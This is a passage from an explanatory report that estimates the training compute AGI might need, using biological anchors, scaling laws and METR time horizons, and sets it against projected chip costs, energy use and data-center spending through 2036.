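# Hardware, compute cost and energy as limits on AGI within a decade

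## The question, the units and the basic calculation

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at the level of skilled people. The companies trying to build it have mostly relied on scale. For the leading language models, training compute, the computation used to produce one model, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to estimates by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks the inputs to AI. Few technologies have grown so fast. In 2024, using a figure of fourfold a year, Epoch AI compared this growth with the peak rates for mobile phone adoption (twofold a year) and human genome sequencing (3.3-fold).

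Growth of this kind needs money, chips, electricity and training data, and any of them could run short. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider it plausible that shortages of data or energy will slow progress before 2030. They consider it equally plausible that progress will continue at its current pace, or accelerate sharply if AI systems begin to speed up AI research.

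The question is whether enough hardware, money and energy will be available by about 2036 to train AGI, which is separate from whether there will be enough to run it. A laboratory trains a model once and can then copy the file for almost nothing, but each copy needs chips and power for as long as it runs. The world might therefore be able to train an AGI but run only a few thousand copies, which would change the economy little.

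### What counts as AGI

The hardware requirement depends on how AGI is defined, and definitions differ a good deal. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), a survey of AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, uses a demanding one. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of that occupation's useful non-physical tasks. Running the system may also cost no more than five times the equivalent human labor. If an hour of a person's work costs $60, the AI must do the same work for $300 or less. A system that passed the skill test but cost $3,000 for that work would not count until better chips or algorithms had cut its cost tenfold.

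The forecasting site Metaculus sets no such limit. According to the copy of its question in Longterm Wiki's *When Will the First General AI System Be Devised*, a single unified system must:

- pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which expert questioning aims to unmask the machine;
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, given suitable robotic hardware and readable instructions;
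- average at least 90% on a large set of questions from many fields of knowledge.

A user's summary on the prediction market Manifold adds a programming test in which the system must solve 90% of problems at the first attempt. The Turing test and the model car each require only one demonstration, so a laboratory could meet Metaculus's criteria with a machine far too expensive for anyone to employ. But the machine would need robotic skill, and the data to train it, which the Forecasting Research Institute's definition does not require.

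OpenAI's stated goal is narrower than either. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision on deep learning and on alignment (making AI systems behave as intended). Fortune (2026) describes it as a system that could set its own research questions. Because this is one occupation rather than all of them, the training run could plausibly be smaller, but the running costs might not be. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI, ranked by use of AI agents, was using more than $600 a day of inference compute (the computation spent on running a trained model) at the prices the company charges customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. An automated researcher would also need chips for testing its ideas (experiment compute).

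The wording of a question alone can change a forecast by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, cites a survey of AI researchers with a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task. For the full automation of labor, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines, the same survey's median was 2116. Sarma and colleagues also find that even people who share a definition and look at the same data disagree widely.

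### The units

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two numbers. Analysts write large totals in powers of ten, so 2e29 means a 2 followed by 29 zeros. FLOP measures an amount of work and is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, which measures speed.

For a language model, a short rule gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. As a token passes forward through the network, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more, so training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, took 3.8e25 FLOP to train, which implies about 15.6 trillion tokens. Some models use only part of their parameters for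 each token, and only those active parameters count in this calculation. Running a finished model requires only the forward pass, or about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token.

Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert computing capacity into H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. An H100 performs about 1e15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers and about 2e15 on less precise 8-bit numbers. In Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, a profile of a data center in Indiana, nearly 500,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips come to about 300,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.6 each. The profile reports speed at 8-bit precision. Dividing the compute for a planned 16-bit run by an 8-bit speed gives only about half the number of chips the run needs.

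No training run keeps its chips at full speed, because they spend part of the time waiting for data or for one another. Utilization is the share of peak speed that a run achieves. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 16,000 H100s for 72 days, according to Epoch AI. At peak speed, those chips would have performed about 1e26 FLOP in that time. Training took about 4e25 FLOP, so utilization was about 40%.

Scaling laws connect these quantities to performance. They are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its number of parameters, its data and its training compute. A common form is

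error = E + A / N^a + B / D^b

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens, and E a floor that no amount of scale removes; researchers fit the other constants to a series of training runs. The returns diminish steadily. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the error above the floor shrinks in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05. Ten times the compute then removes 11% of it, and the next tenfold removes 11% of what remains. The formula predicts error on text, and nobody knows which value of that error corresponds to AGI.

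Better methods also raise algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given amount of training compute yields. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year. If a result later takes a tenth of the compute it took in 2025, a run of 5e26 FLOP at that later date has an effective compute of 5e27 FLOP in 2025 terms.

Time horizon measures a model's ability rather than hardware. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sets them software tasks and estimates the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. Length here means the time a skilled person needs, not the time the model takes. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in May 2026 a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, meaning it could finish about four in five tasks that take a skilled person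 that long.

### The basic calculation

With these units the training question reduces to one inequality. AGI is feasible in a given year when

physical training compute × algorithmic efficiency ≥ the requirement

Here the requirement is the FLOP that AGI would take with the methods of the reference year, and algorithmic efficiency equals 1 in that year. Physical compute is whichever of these is smallest:

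- money × FLOP per dollar;
- the FLOP that the available chips can perform during the run;
- the FLOP that the available electricity can support;
- the FLOP that the available data can usefully absorb.

As an invented example, suppose the requirement is 1e31 FLOP with 2025 methods, and algorithms have improved fiftyfold since then. The developer has enough money for 1e30 FLOP, chips for 5e29, data for 6e29 and power for 2e29. Power is therefore the limit. With the fiftyfold improvement, 2e29 FLOP is equivalent to 1e31 FLOP with 2025 methods, which just meets the requirement. Doubling the budget would not increase the usable compute unless the extra money went into power supply.

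The caps are less rigid than they appear in the list. Epoch AI judged in 2024 that a developer willing to pay for new gas or solar generation could expand its power supply within three to five years of deciding to. This lead time, the delay between decision and use, matters a great deal when the deadline is 2036. Efficiency gains can also be counted twice, because some estimates of the requirement already assume future methods and should not be multiplied by algorithmic progress again.

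The number of AGI copies running at once, times the FLOP/s each one uses, cannot exceed the FLOP/s supplied by the chips left over for inference. Training and inference draw on the same chips, though a developer can switch chips to inference once a training run ends.

### A run of 2e29 FLOP

A training run of 2e29 FLOP is a convenient example. Epoch AI judged a run of this size likely to be feasible by 2030, and it would exceed GPT-4's training compute by about the same factor as GPT-4's exceeded GPT-2's. It is not an estimate of what AGI needs. By the rule above, training a model of 40 trillion parameters on about 830 trillion tokens would take this much compute.

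If the run lasts 180 days, or about 15.6 million seconds, the chips must deliver 1.3e22 FLOP/s. At 40% utilization, their combined peak speed must be 3.2e22 FLOP/s, which requires about 32 million H100-equivalents at 1e15 FLOP/s each.

The figure of 32 million is on the cautious side, since other reasonable assumptions give lower ones. With 8-bit arithmetic throughout, 16 million would be enough. A nine-month run would need 21 million in 16-bit, or fewer than 11 million in 8-bit. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months are sub-optimal, because algorithms and chips keep improving and a developer locked into an old run cannot use the better ones.

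Anthropic uses Amazon-owned chips at New Carlisle. In mid-2026, Epoch AI put the site at roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents, 1.1 GW and $35 billion of capital expenditure (capex, money spent on lasting assets). That is about $50,000 and 1.6 kW per H100-equivalent.

Newer figures barely change the result. As of October 2026, Epoch AI put the site at 818,000 H100-equivalents and $39.3 billion, or $48,000 per H100-equivalent. The listed power, 1,037 MW, is lower than the earlier 1.1 GW because it covers only the computing hardware. For companies such as Amazon, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) multiplies this "IT power" by about 1.2 to include cooling and other overheads, which gives 1.24 GW for the site, or 1.5 kW per H100-equivalent. These are outside estimates from satellite images, permits and company statements, and about 80% of the IT power estimates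 fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. They also describe one site with one company's own chips. Still, the power figure is close to the 1.7 kW that Epoch AI calculated in 2024 for an actual H100, including its share of the building's power use.

At these rates, 32 million H100-equivalents would cost $1.6 trillion and draw about 51 GW, equivalent to 46 sites the size of New Carlisle in mid-2026. Both totals assume 2026 hardware, and later chips should lower them. The $1.6 trillion also includes the full price of the equipment for a single six-month run, although the owner would be able to use it for other work for years.

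### Where training runs stand

Published estimates are still far below 2e29. All the estimates in the table come from Epoch AI except the one for Grok 4. Epoch AI names Grok 4 as the largest known training run.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Epoch's confidence | 2e29 is larger by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1e25 | Low precision | 9,500x |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8e25 | High precision | 5,300x |
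| GPT-4.5 | 6.4e25 | Low precision | 3,100x |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5e26 | Speculative | 1,300x |
| Grok-3 | 4.6e26 | High precision | 430x |
| Grok 4 | about 5e26 | Not stated | 400x |

The weaker entries are uncertain because Epoch often infers compute from benchmark scores when a developer gives too little detail. When Epoch tested this method on models of known size, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

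Grok 4 dates from mid-2025, and neither Epoch nor any developer appears to have published an estimate for a closed model of 2026. The fivefold trend implies a record of about 2.5e27 FLOP by mid-2026. Somebody may have trained such a model and kept the figure private, or single runs may have stopped growing so fast. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that GPT-5 broke the pattern of earlier GPT releases, each roughly a hundred times larger than the last. If GPT-5 had followed that pattern, its pretraining (the initial stage of training, on general data) would have taken 1e27 FLOP. Bengio and colleagues note that gains now come increasingly from techniques applied after pretraining, including more computation at the time of use, so the size of the pretraining run is a poorer guide to ability than it used to be.

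The hardware for larger runs exists. If Anthropic used the whole New Carlisle site, as it stood in mid-2026, for one run, it could perform about 4.4e27 FLOP in 180 days at 40% utilization. That is nearly nine times the Grok 4 estimate.

A training run of 2e29 FLOP would use 400 times as much compute as Grok 4's. Runs would reach that size by early 2029 if compute grew fivefold a year and by late 2029 if it grew fourfold, in line with Epoch's date of 2030. Growth of only about 1.8-fold a year would be enough to reach it by the end of 2035.

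## How much computation AGI might need

The computation AGI would require is the least certain number in the inequality. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) consider the growth of computing power fairly easy to forecast, because it has been steady for a decade or longer. They find it much harder to predict how that computing power will translate into ability. Forecasters have estimated the requirement by comparing machines with the human brain, extending scaling laws until a model's writing would pass for an expert's, and projecting the abilities of current systems forward. Their estimates range from about 1e24 to 1e41 FLOP.

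### The brain's computing power

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) asked how many FLOP/s a computer would need to perform tasks as well as the brain, given the right software. Carlsmith, a philosopher, wrote the report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and consulted more than 30 experts.

Carlsmith relied most on what he calls the mechanistic method, which estimates the FLOP/s needed to model the brain's signalling closely enough to reproduce what it does. A rough version of the calculation assumes that the brain has 1e14 to 1e15 synapses (connections between neurons), that each passes on 0.1 to 1 signals a second, and that a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to imitate the effect of each signal. Multiplying the low values gives 1e13 FLOP/s, and multiplying the high values gives 1e17. He considers that range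 plausible.

His other methods served mainly as checks. He estimated the computation needed for parts of the brain that artificial networks can already partly imitate, such as the retina and the visual cortex, and scaled it up to the whole brain. The visual cortex gave weak evidence that the range is not much too low, while some models of the retina gave higher estimates. He also calculated an upper limit from the brain's energy use and Landauer's principle, a physical law that sets the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information.

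Carlsmith concludes that 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the human brain, and gives a probability below 10% that more than 1e21 FLOP/s is needed. On his central estimate, one H100 matches the brain's computing speed, though it might not have enough memory. He warns that the experts he consulted may have leaned toward low figures.

These are speeds for running a mind, though they are often misread as training requirements. The simplest way to estimate training compute from them is to multiply by the time a person spends learning. Thirty years is about 9.5e8 seconds, so a brain at 1e15 FLOP/s performs about 1e24 FLOP by the age of 30. If machines learned as efficiently as people, a training run of that size would be enough. Training Grok 4 took about 5e26 FLOP, roughly 500 times as much, and the model did not meet any of the definitions of AGI given earlier.

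An error in the brain estimate probably does not explain the whole gap. Even at 1e17 FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range, 30 years of brain activity comes to only 1e26 FLOP, a fifth of Grok 4's total. The brain probably learns more from each operation than present training methods do. Evolution also shaped the brain's structure before birth, giving it a head start that the calculation leaves out.

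The comparison therefore disproves the claim that AGI would follow as soon as a training run matched the computation in a human upbringing, but it does not establish the minimum computation AGI needs. If the estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s for the brain is right, human children show that some learning process, starting from what the genome provides, can produce general intelligence with about 1e24 FLOP. Nobody knows how to build that process, and present methods are at least 500 times less efficient.

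### Cotra's anchors

Cotra's draft report for Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), drew on Carlsmith's work to estimate the compute needed to train transformative AI (TAI). She defined TAI as a model that, run in many copies, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This definition is based on impact rather than skill, but a system that met it would probably be close to AGI. Epoch AI has summarized her anchors, all of which assume the algorithms of 2020.

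For the lifetime anchor, Epoch AI gives a starting figure of about 1e27 FLOP, a thousand times the simple product above, and a final median of 1e28. Cotra thought the starting figure was too low, partly because human-built devices tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. The starting figure also implied a substantial chance that a training run as large as the one for AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 StarCraft-playing system, would already have been transformative.

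The evolution anchor is an estimate of the total computation done by every nervous system since the first neurons. Cotra assumed about 1e21 creatures alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode worm. Her total of 1e41 FLOP over roughly 600 million years, or 2e16 seconds, implies about 5,000 FLOP/s per creature. Re-running evolution would also require simulating the creatures' environment, and the estimate excludes that computation.

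Most of the weight falls on three neural-network anchors. They assume a model that performs about as many FLOP as the brain per subjective second, the time in which the model takes in as much data as a person does in one second. For text, that is three or four words. The training requirement is then

FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per data point × number of data points

Scaling laws give the number of data points for a given number of parameters. Cotra calls the middle term the effective horizon length, meaning how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. This takes almost no time when the task is predicting the next word, but might take years when the task is running a company. Each of her three bands covers a thousandfold range of lengths, and moving up one band multiplies the computation required by about 300.

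The genome anchor assumes a model that runs at the brain's speed but has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, which is under a billion. It also assumes that each data point takes years, as feedback on a genome's fitness does.

| Anchor | Basis | Median FLOP, 2020 methods | Weight | Converted to 2026 methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain, birth to age 32 | 1e28 | 5% | 1.4e25 |
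| Short horizon | 1 second to 17 minutes | 1e32 | 15% | 1.4e29 |
| Genome | Parameters equal to bytes in the genome | 1e33 | 10% | 1.4e30 |
| Medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days | 3e34 | 30% | 4e31 |
| Long horizon | 12 days to 32 years | 1e37 | 20% | 1.4e34 |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 1e41 | 10% | 1.4e38 |

Cotra reserved the remaining 10% for the possibility that every anchor is far too low. The last column is this report's rough conversion of the figures for comparison with current training runs. It assumes that algorithms have improved threefold a year since 2020. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, takes that rate from Epoch AI. The conversion is least reliable for the lifetime anchor, because Cotra expected less room for improvement where the requirement was already low.

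The weights add up to 50% in the medium-horizon band, counting from the smallest compute estimate upward. Epoch AI names the choice of horizon length as the largest source of uncertainty, since it could be anything from one second to a billion seconds.

Forecasts of when enough compute will be available can differ by decades even if they assume the same requirement. Cotra's model put the probability at about 46% by 2050. An analysis by Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute kept her estimate of the compute needed but replaced her assumptions about chip prices, spending and algorithms with superforecasters' median forecasts from 2022. With these changes, the probability was only 35% by 2070.

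Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, moved the other way, giving transformative AI a 15% probability by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of 2040. Progress had been faster than she expected, and she had loosened her definition of transformative. She also now thought that training on short tasks might be enough, which shifts probability from the 1e37 end of the table toward 1e32.

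The retrospective attributes most of the error in her original dates to her estimate of algorithmic progress, about 30% a year. It also argues that evidence since 2020 has narrowed the range of plausible anchors. The anchor measured in seconds must be wrong, because models now handle tasks that take people hours and still aren't AGI. Few human projects need years, so the anchor measured in years is probably wrong too.

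That argument treats two different horizons as one. Cotra's horizon is the length of experience behind each piece of feedback in training, while the other is the length of task a finished model can complete. A model can learn mostly from short pieces of text and still do work that takes a person a day. If anything, that supports the short-horizon anchor, although developers now also train models on longer tasks.

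### Whether biology constrains the answer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist known for his warnings about the technology, rejected the whole method in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argued that engineers and evolution work by different means, so the amount of computation in a brain, or in the evolution that produced it, places no useful limit on what a machine will need. He also expected a paradigm change that the model could not represent as a steady gain in efficiency. Because researchers would be looking for such shortcuts, he thought AGI would arrive before the 2050s, whether or not it came from deep learning.

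Yudkowsky somewhat reluctantly offered his own anchor. According to *Biological Anchors*, an earlier post on Astral Codex Ten, he put the computation needed for training somewhere between that of a human childhood and that of all of evolution. In Cotra's numbers, that is between 1e28 and 1e41 FLOP, and the width of this range lends some support to his complaint.

One reply is that the anchors are meant to show how much compute would be enough, which is how Carlsmith describes his own estimates. A method that needs less compute would then bring AGI sooner without contradicting the anchors. This reply works better for estimates of the brain's speed than for estimates of training compute, because Carlsmith's figures assume the right software, which training has to produce.

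The retrospective offers a different defense, which is that up to 2026 no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky described had appeared, the scaling laws had mostly held, and effective compute had proved a good measure of progress. It concedes that he was right to expect AGI before 2050. But this record supports only the use of compute to track progress, which requires no knowledge of brains. Sarma and colleagues write that the link from brain-equivalent compute to AGI is "assumed rather than demonstrated". They add that modest changes to the biological estimates can move the forecast by decades, and that nobody has systematically replicated Cotra's model or tried to break it.

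### An upper bound from scaling laws

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, which Barnett and Besiroglu introduced in 2023, estimates how much training computation a model would need before its writing became very hard to tell from a human expert's. It does not rely on comparisons with the brain.

The method starts from the error formula in the previous section, where the floor E represents the unpredictability of the text itself. The error above the floor measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of real text. It is also the average amount of evidence that each token gives an ideal judge who is trying to tell the two apart. The judge adds up this evidence until it is strong enough:

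tokens needed ≈ ln(odds required) / (error − E)

Suppose the judge starts undecided and wants to be 90% sure, which means odds of 9 to 1. The natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2. If the model's error is 0.1 above the floor, dividing 2.2 by 0.1 gives the 22 tokens an ideal judge needs. People are much worse judges, so Epoch AI multiplies this by a slowdown factor with a median of 53, which gives about 1,200 tokens, or two pages.

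The same calculation can be run in reverse to estimate a training requirement. Epoch AI chose scientific writing as its test because it thought a machine whose papers pass for real ones would probably transform the economy. It assumed a likely range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens for the length over which the model's text must pass as human, with a midpoint of about 21,000. A human judge would need that midpoint number of tokens to tell the difference if the model's error were within 0.0055 of the lowest possible error. Reaching that level would take about 1.2e34 FLOP with 2023 algorithms and the best split between parameters and data, based on the constants Epoch AI uses from a scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022.

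The figure is extremely sensitive to its inputs. In this scaling law, halving the error above the floor takes about 90 times as much compute. Epoch AI got the slowdown factor by polling its own staff and describes it as perhaps the most subjective number in the model. The staff's 15th and 85th percentiles were about 10 and 290. A factor of 290 would lower the requirement to 2e29 FLOP, the size of the example run, while a factor of 10 would raise it to about 7e38 FLOP.

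Epoch AI regards the result as a soft upper bound, because someone may find a way to automate good reasoning that takes less computation than imitating human text so closely. A judge can also catch a machine by harmless quirks of style, so a model could do the work long before it passed the test. To allow for this, Epoch AI moves its estimates two sevenths of the way toward 1e25 FLOP on a logarithmic scale, which lowers 1.2e34 to about 3e31.

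AGI might also need more computation than this bound. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula to internet text and to models far smaller than the ones considered here, and nobody knows whether it stays accurate when error is so close to its minimum. A model with low average error can still make rare mistakes that ruin a long piece of work. A model that can write a convincing paper may also get the results wrong, since real research includes running the experiments. Epoch AI's calculation gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030 under its default settings, but Epoch cautioned that this was the output of an extrapolation rather than its considered view.

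### Projecting from current systems

Another approach is to measure what models can do now and how far they are from doing the tasks that matter. The usual measure is METR's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert working time, that a model is expected to complete half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours.

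The series largely ends there because the tests have run out of hard enough tasks. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that its current tasks do not give reliable measurements above 16 hours. In June it described its figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust. The lack of higher figures therefore does not show whether progress has slowed.

Forecasters disagree about what time horizon would amount to AGI. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a post by a METR researcher, uses one working month (167 hours), roughly how long a new employee's first project might take. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, also uses a month, but at 80% reliability. It treats this as the point where AI research might speed up substantially, rather than as AGI. The forecasting group AI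 Futures Project uses METR's horizons to set the effective compute needed for an "automated coder", an AI that the leading company would choose to keep over its human software engineers.

A horizon can be converted to FLOP by assuming that longer horizons come from more effective compute, which Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate is growing tenfold a year. According to the METR researcher, horizons have doubled every four months since 2024, or every seven months since 2019. At those rates, going from 16 hours to one month (167 working hours) takes 3.4 doublings, or about 14 or 24 months, and effective compute would grow roughly 13-fold or 95-fold in that time. The fivefold trend implies a record of about 2.5e27 FLOP in mid-2026, so a one-month horizon would take about 3e28 to 2e29 FLOP with 2026 methods. For a working year of 2,000 hours, the same calculation gives 5e29 to 3e31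 FLOP.

The second pair of figures is much less reliable. The METR researcher advises against extending the lines much past a month, because AI may by then be speeding up its own development, and because growth in compute may slow around 2030. The tasks are also tidier than most real work, because each has a clear goal and an easily scored result. All of them involve software, which is only a small part of the work in the Forecasting Research Institute's definition.

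Reliability matters as much as task length. At 80% success, the Mythos preview's horizon was only about three hours. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts a far larger gap by the end of 2026 on programming tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas: years to decades at 50% reliability, but only hours or days at 90%. A system with a one-month horizon could therefore be close to AGI or merely very good at well-specified programming.

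### The range to carry forward

The estimates assume methods from different years, so they need to be converted to a single year's methods before they are compared. Dividing the Direct Approach's figures by 27, for three years of threefold improvement a year, gives about 1e30 FLOP after Epoch AI's downward adjustment and 4e32 before it. The short-horizon, genome and medium-horizon anchors run from 1.4e29 to 4e31, and the projections from time horizons run from 3e28 to 3e31. These estimates agree better than their different methods would suggest, but the agreement is weak evidence because all of them depend on contestable choices about what length of task or text is enough, and most also rely on scaling laws.

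A reasonable working range is 1e28 to 1e34 FLOP with 2026 methods, centered on about 1e30 or 1e31. The bottom of the range is four times the record implied for mid-2026, and the top is close to Cotra's long-horizon anchor. OpenAI's automated researcher would probably need an amount in the lower half of the range, while meeting the Forecasting Research Institute's broader definition would take more.

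Some probability, perhaps a tenth or more, should stay outside the range. Sarma and colleagues describe the position of Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, who argues that language models like today's cannot reach human-level intelligence because they lack a model of the world and the ability to plan. If he is right, no amount of compute would be enough with 2026 methods. On the other hand, a new approach might need less than 1e28.

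A run of 2e29 FLOP today would fall short of the center of the range. In 2030, after four more years of threefold annual improvement, the same run would be equivalent to about 1.6e31 FLOP in 2026 terms, which exceeds the center. Crossing the whole range, which spans six orders of magnitude, would take six years if effective compute grows tenfold a year and about twenty if it doubles each year.

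## How much money there will be for compute

The size of a training run depends on how much its developer spends on compute, how much of that goes to one run, and how much computation a dollar buys:

training compute = yearly compute spending × share spent on one run × FLOP per dollar

In Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, the cost of training has risen about 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar about 1.49-fold. Together, these imply that training compute grows about 5.2-fold a year, close to the fivefold growth that Epoch AI measures directly. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for about three quarters of that growth and better chips for the rest, so the forecast depends mainly on how long spending can keep rising.

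### What companies spend now

Laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from hyperscalers, the few companies that run data centers on the largest scale. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts these companies' capital expenditures at $241 billion in 2024, $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026. FactSet (2026) expected somewhat less, more than $690 billion from Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle in their 2026 fiscal years. Some of this money goes to things other than AI hardware, such as Amazon's warehouses. The research firm IDC, which counts only AI infrastructure but includes spending worldwide, forecasts $521 billion for 2026, according to Mint (2026).

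The hyperscalers used to pay for this out of their earnings. Epoch AI compared the five companies' capex with their operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before it invests anything. From the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, capex grew about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%. If both trends continued, capex would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, though choosing a different starting point for the trends shifts that date by a quarter or so. Oracle's capex had already exceeded its cash flow and Amazon's was about to, while Microsoft's would not until 2028. All five companies are still profitable, because accounting rules spread the cost of a data center over its life, but further growth in capex has to come from savings, loans or new shares. Alphabet has already raised $85 billion in equity, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers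 may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*.

AI laboratories' compute budgets are smaller than hyperscaler capex but growing faster. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, up from $433 million in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that spending is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Adding these sums to hyperscaler capex would count much of the money twice, because Amazon, for example, recovers the cost of its chips through the rent Anthropic pays.

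OpenAI had 1.9 GW of data center capacity at the end of 2025 and expected a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The Bulgarian news site Fakti reports that Nvidia's chief executive announced a commitment of 12 GW by 2030. That sounds slower, and the two are hard to reconcile unless the commitment covers only part of OpenAI's plan. Building 12 GW would cost about $360 billion at the typical rate of $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power given in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, and would supply only about a quarter of the 51 GW that the 2e29 FLOP run needs on mid-2026 hardware.

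Laboratories can also get more compute by taking a larger share of existing chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The total was probably still under half with the laboratories inside Google and Meta included. The rest ran recommendation systems, smaller developers' models and other workloads.

### What a dollar buys

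Epoch AI estimated the 49% annual improvement in chip performance per dollar from sales data for 24 kinds of chip, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. For each quarter since 2023, it divided the combined performance of all the chips sold by the money spent on them, adjusted for inflation. Performance per dollar barely moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, so the estimated rate depends heavily on the period measured.

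The measure multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that runs twice as fast by halving its precision therefore scores no higher, even though a developer that can train at the lower precision benefits. The measure also uses peak speeds from specification sheets and the price of the chip without the server or building around it.

Performance per dollar also depends on who makes the chip. In late 2025, Nvidia's GB300 gave 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as an H100, while Google's TPU v6e gave 5.9 times as much. Part of the difference comes from Epoch AI's method, which prices Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturers and Nvidia's at what customers pay, including Nvidia's profit. But a company with its own chips does avoid paying that profit.

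### The price of the 2e29 FLOP run

At mid-2026 prices, the 32 million H100-equivalents for this run would cost about $1.6 trillion. If the whole bill fell as fast as chip performance per dollar rose, it would be about $720 billion in mid-2028 and $325 billion in mid-2030. The confidence interval on that rate of improvement gives a range of $210 billion to $470 billion for 2030.

The price might fall more slowly, since the 49% applies to chips. Of the $44 billion that Epoch AI estimates for a gigawatt of server power, $14 billion goes on buildings, cooling and other non-computing items. The 2030 price would be about $730 billion if that third never got cheaper per unit of compute, which is too pessimistic because the cost of buildings and cooling depends mostly on power, and newer chips need less power for the same work. The starting price, which comes from a single site, New Carlisle, may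 also be too high. Colossus 2 in Memphis has about twice the computing capacity, 1.5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. The largest sites are only now approaching a gigawatt, so at $44 billion per gigawatt, Colossus 2 would cost about $29,000 per H100-equivalent. That would cut the $1.6 trillion to about $0.9 trillion.

These are all purchase prices. A six-month run uses up only a small part of the equipment's life, and afterwards the owner can train other models, serve customers or rent the chips out. The cost of the run itself includes its share of the purchase price, spread over the hardware's life, plus a return for investors and running costs. Using this method, Epoch AI estimated that a typical American data center with 1 GW of server power costs $8.5 billion a year, or about 22% of its $38 billion purchase price. Operating expenses, including electricity, make up only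 $0.9 billion of that annual cost.

At 22 cents on the dollar, $1.6 trillion of equipment costs about $360 billion a year, so 180 days of use costs about $180 billion, or a ninth of the purchase price. The 180-day cost would be about $270 billion if the chips stayed useful for three years and $145 billion if they stayed useful for seven. These figures assume that somebody pays for the rest of the chips' useful life. A developer that bought the chips for one run and had no further use for them would pay the whole $1.6 trillion.

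Renting compute costs more than owning it. In 2025, as OpenAI's capacity rose from 0.6 to 1.9 GW, its cloud bill was $16 billion, according to media reports. If its capacity averaged about 1.25 GW, it paid roughly $13 billion per gigawatt, or one and a half times the ownership cost.

### Projecting a laboratory's budget

The remaining quantity is the share of a laboratory's budget that goes to one training run. Most of the budget goes elsewhere, partly because the laboratory has to serve its customers. Even within research, final training runs account for only a minority of compute spending, according to a headline in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The table below assumes that one run receives a fifth of a year's spending, which for a six-month run means about 40% of the laboratory's chips.

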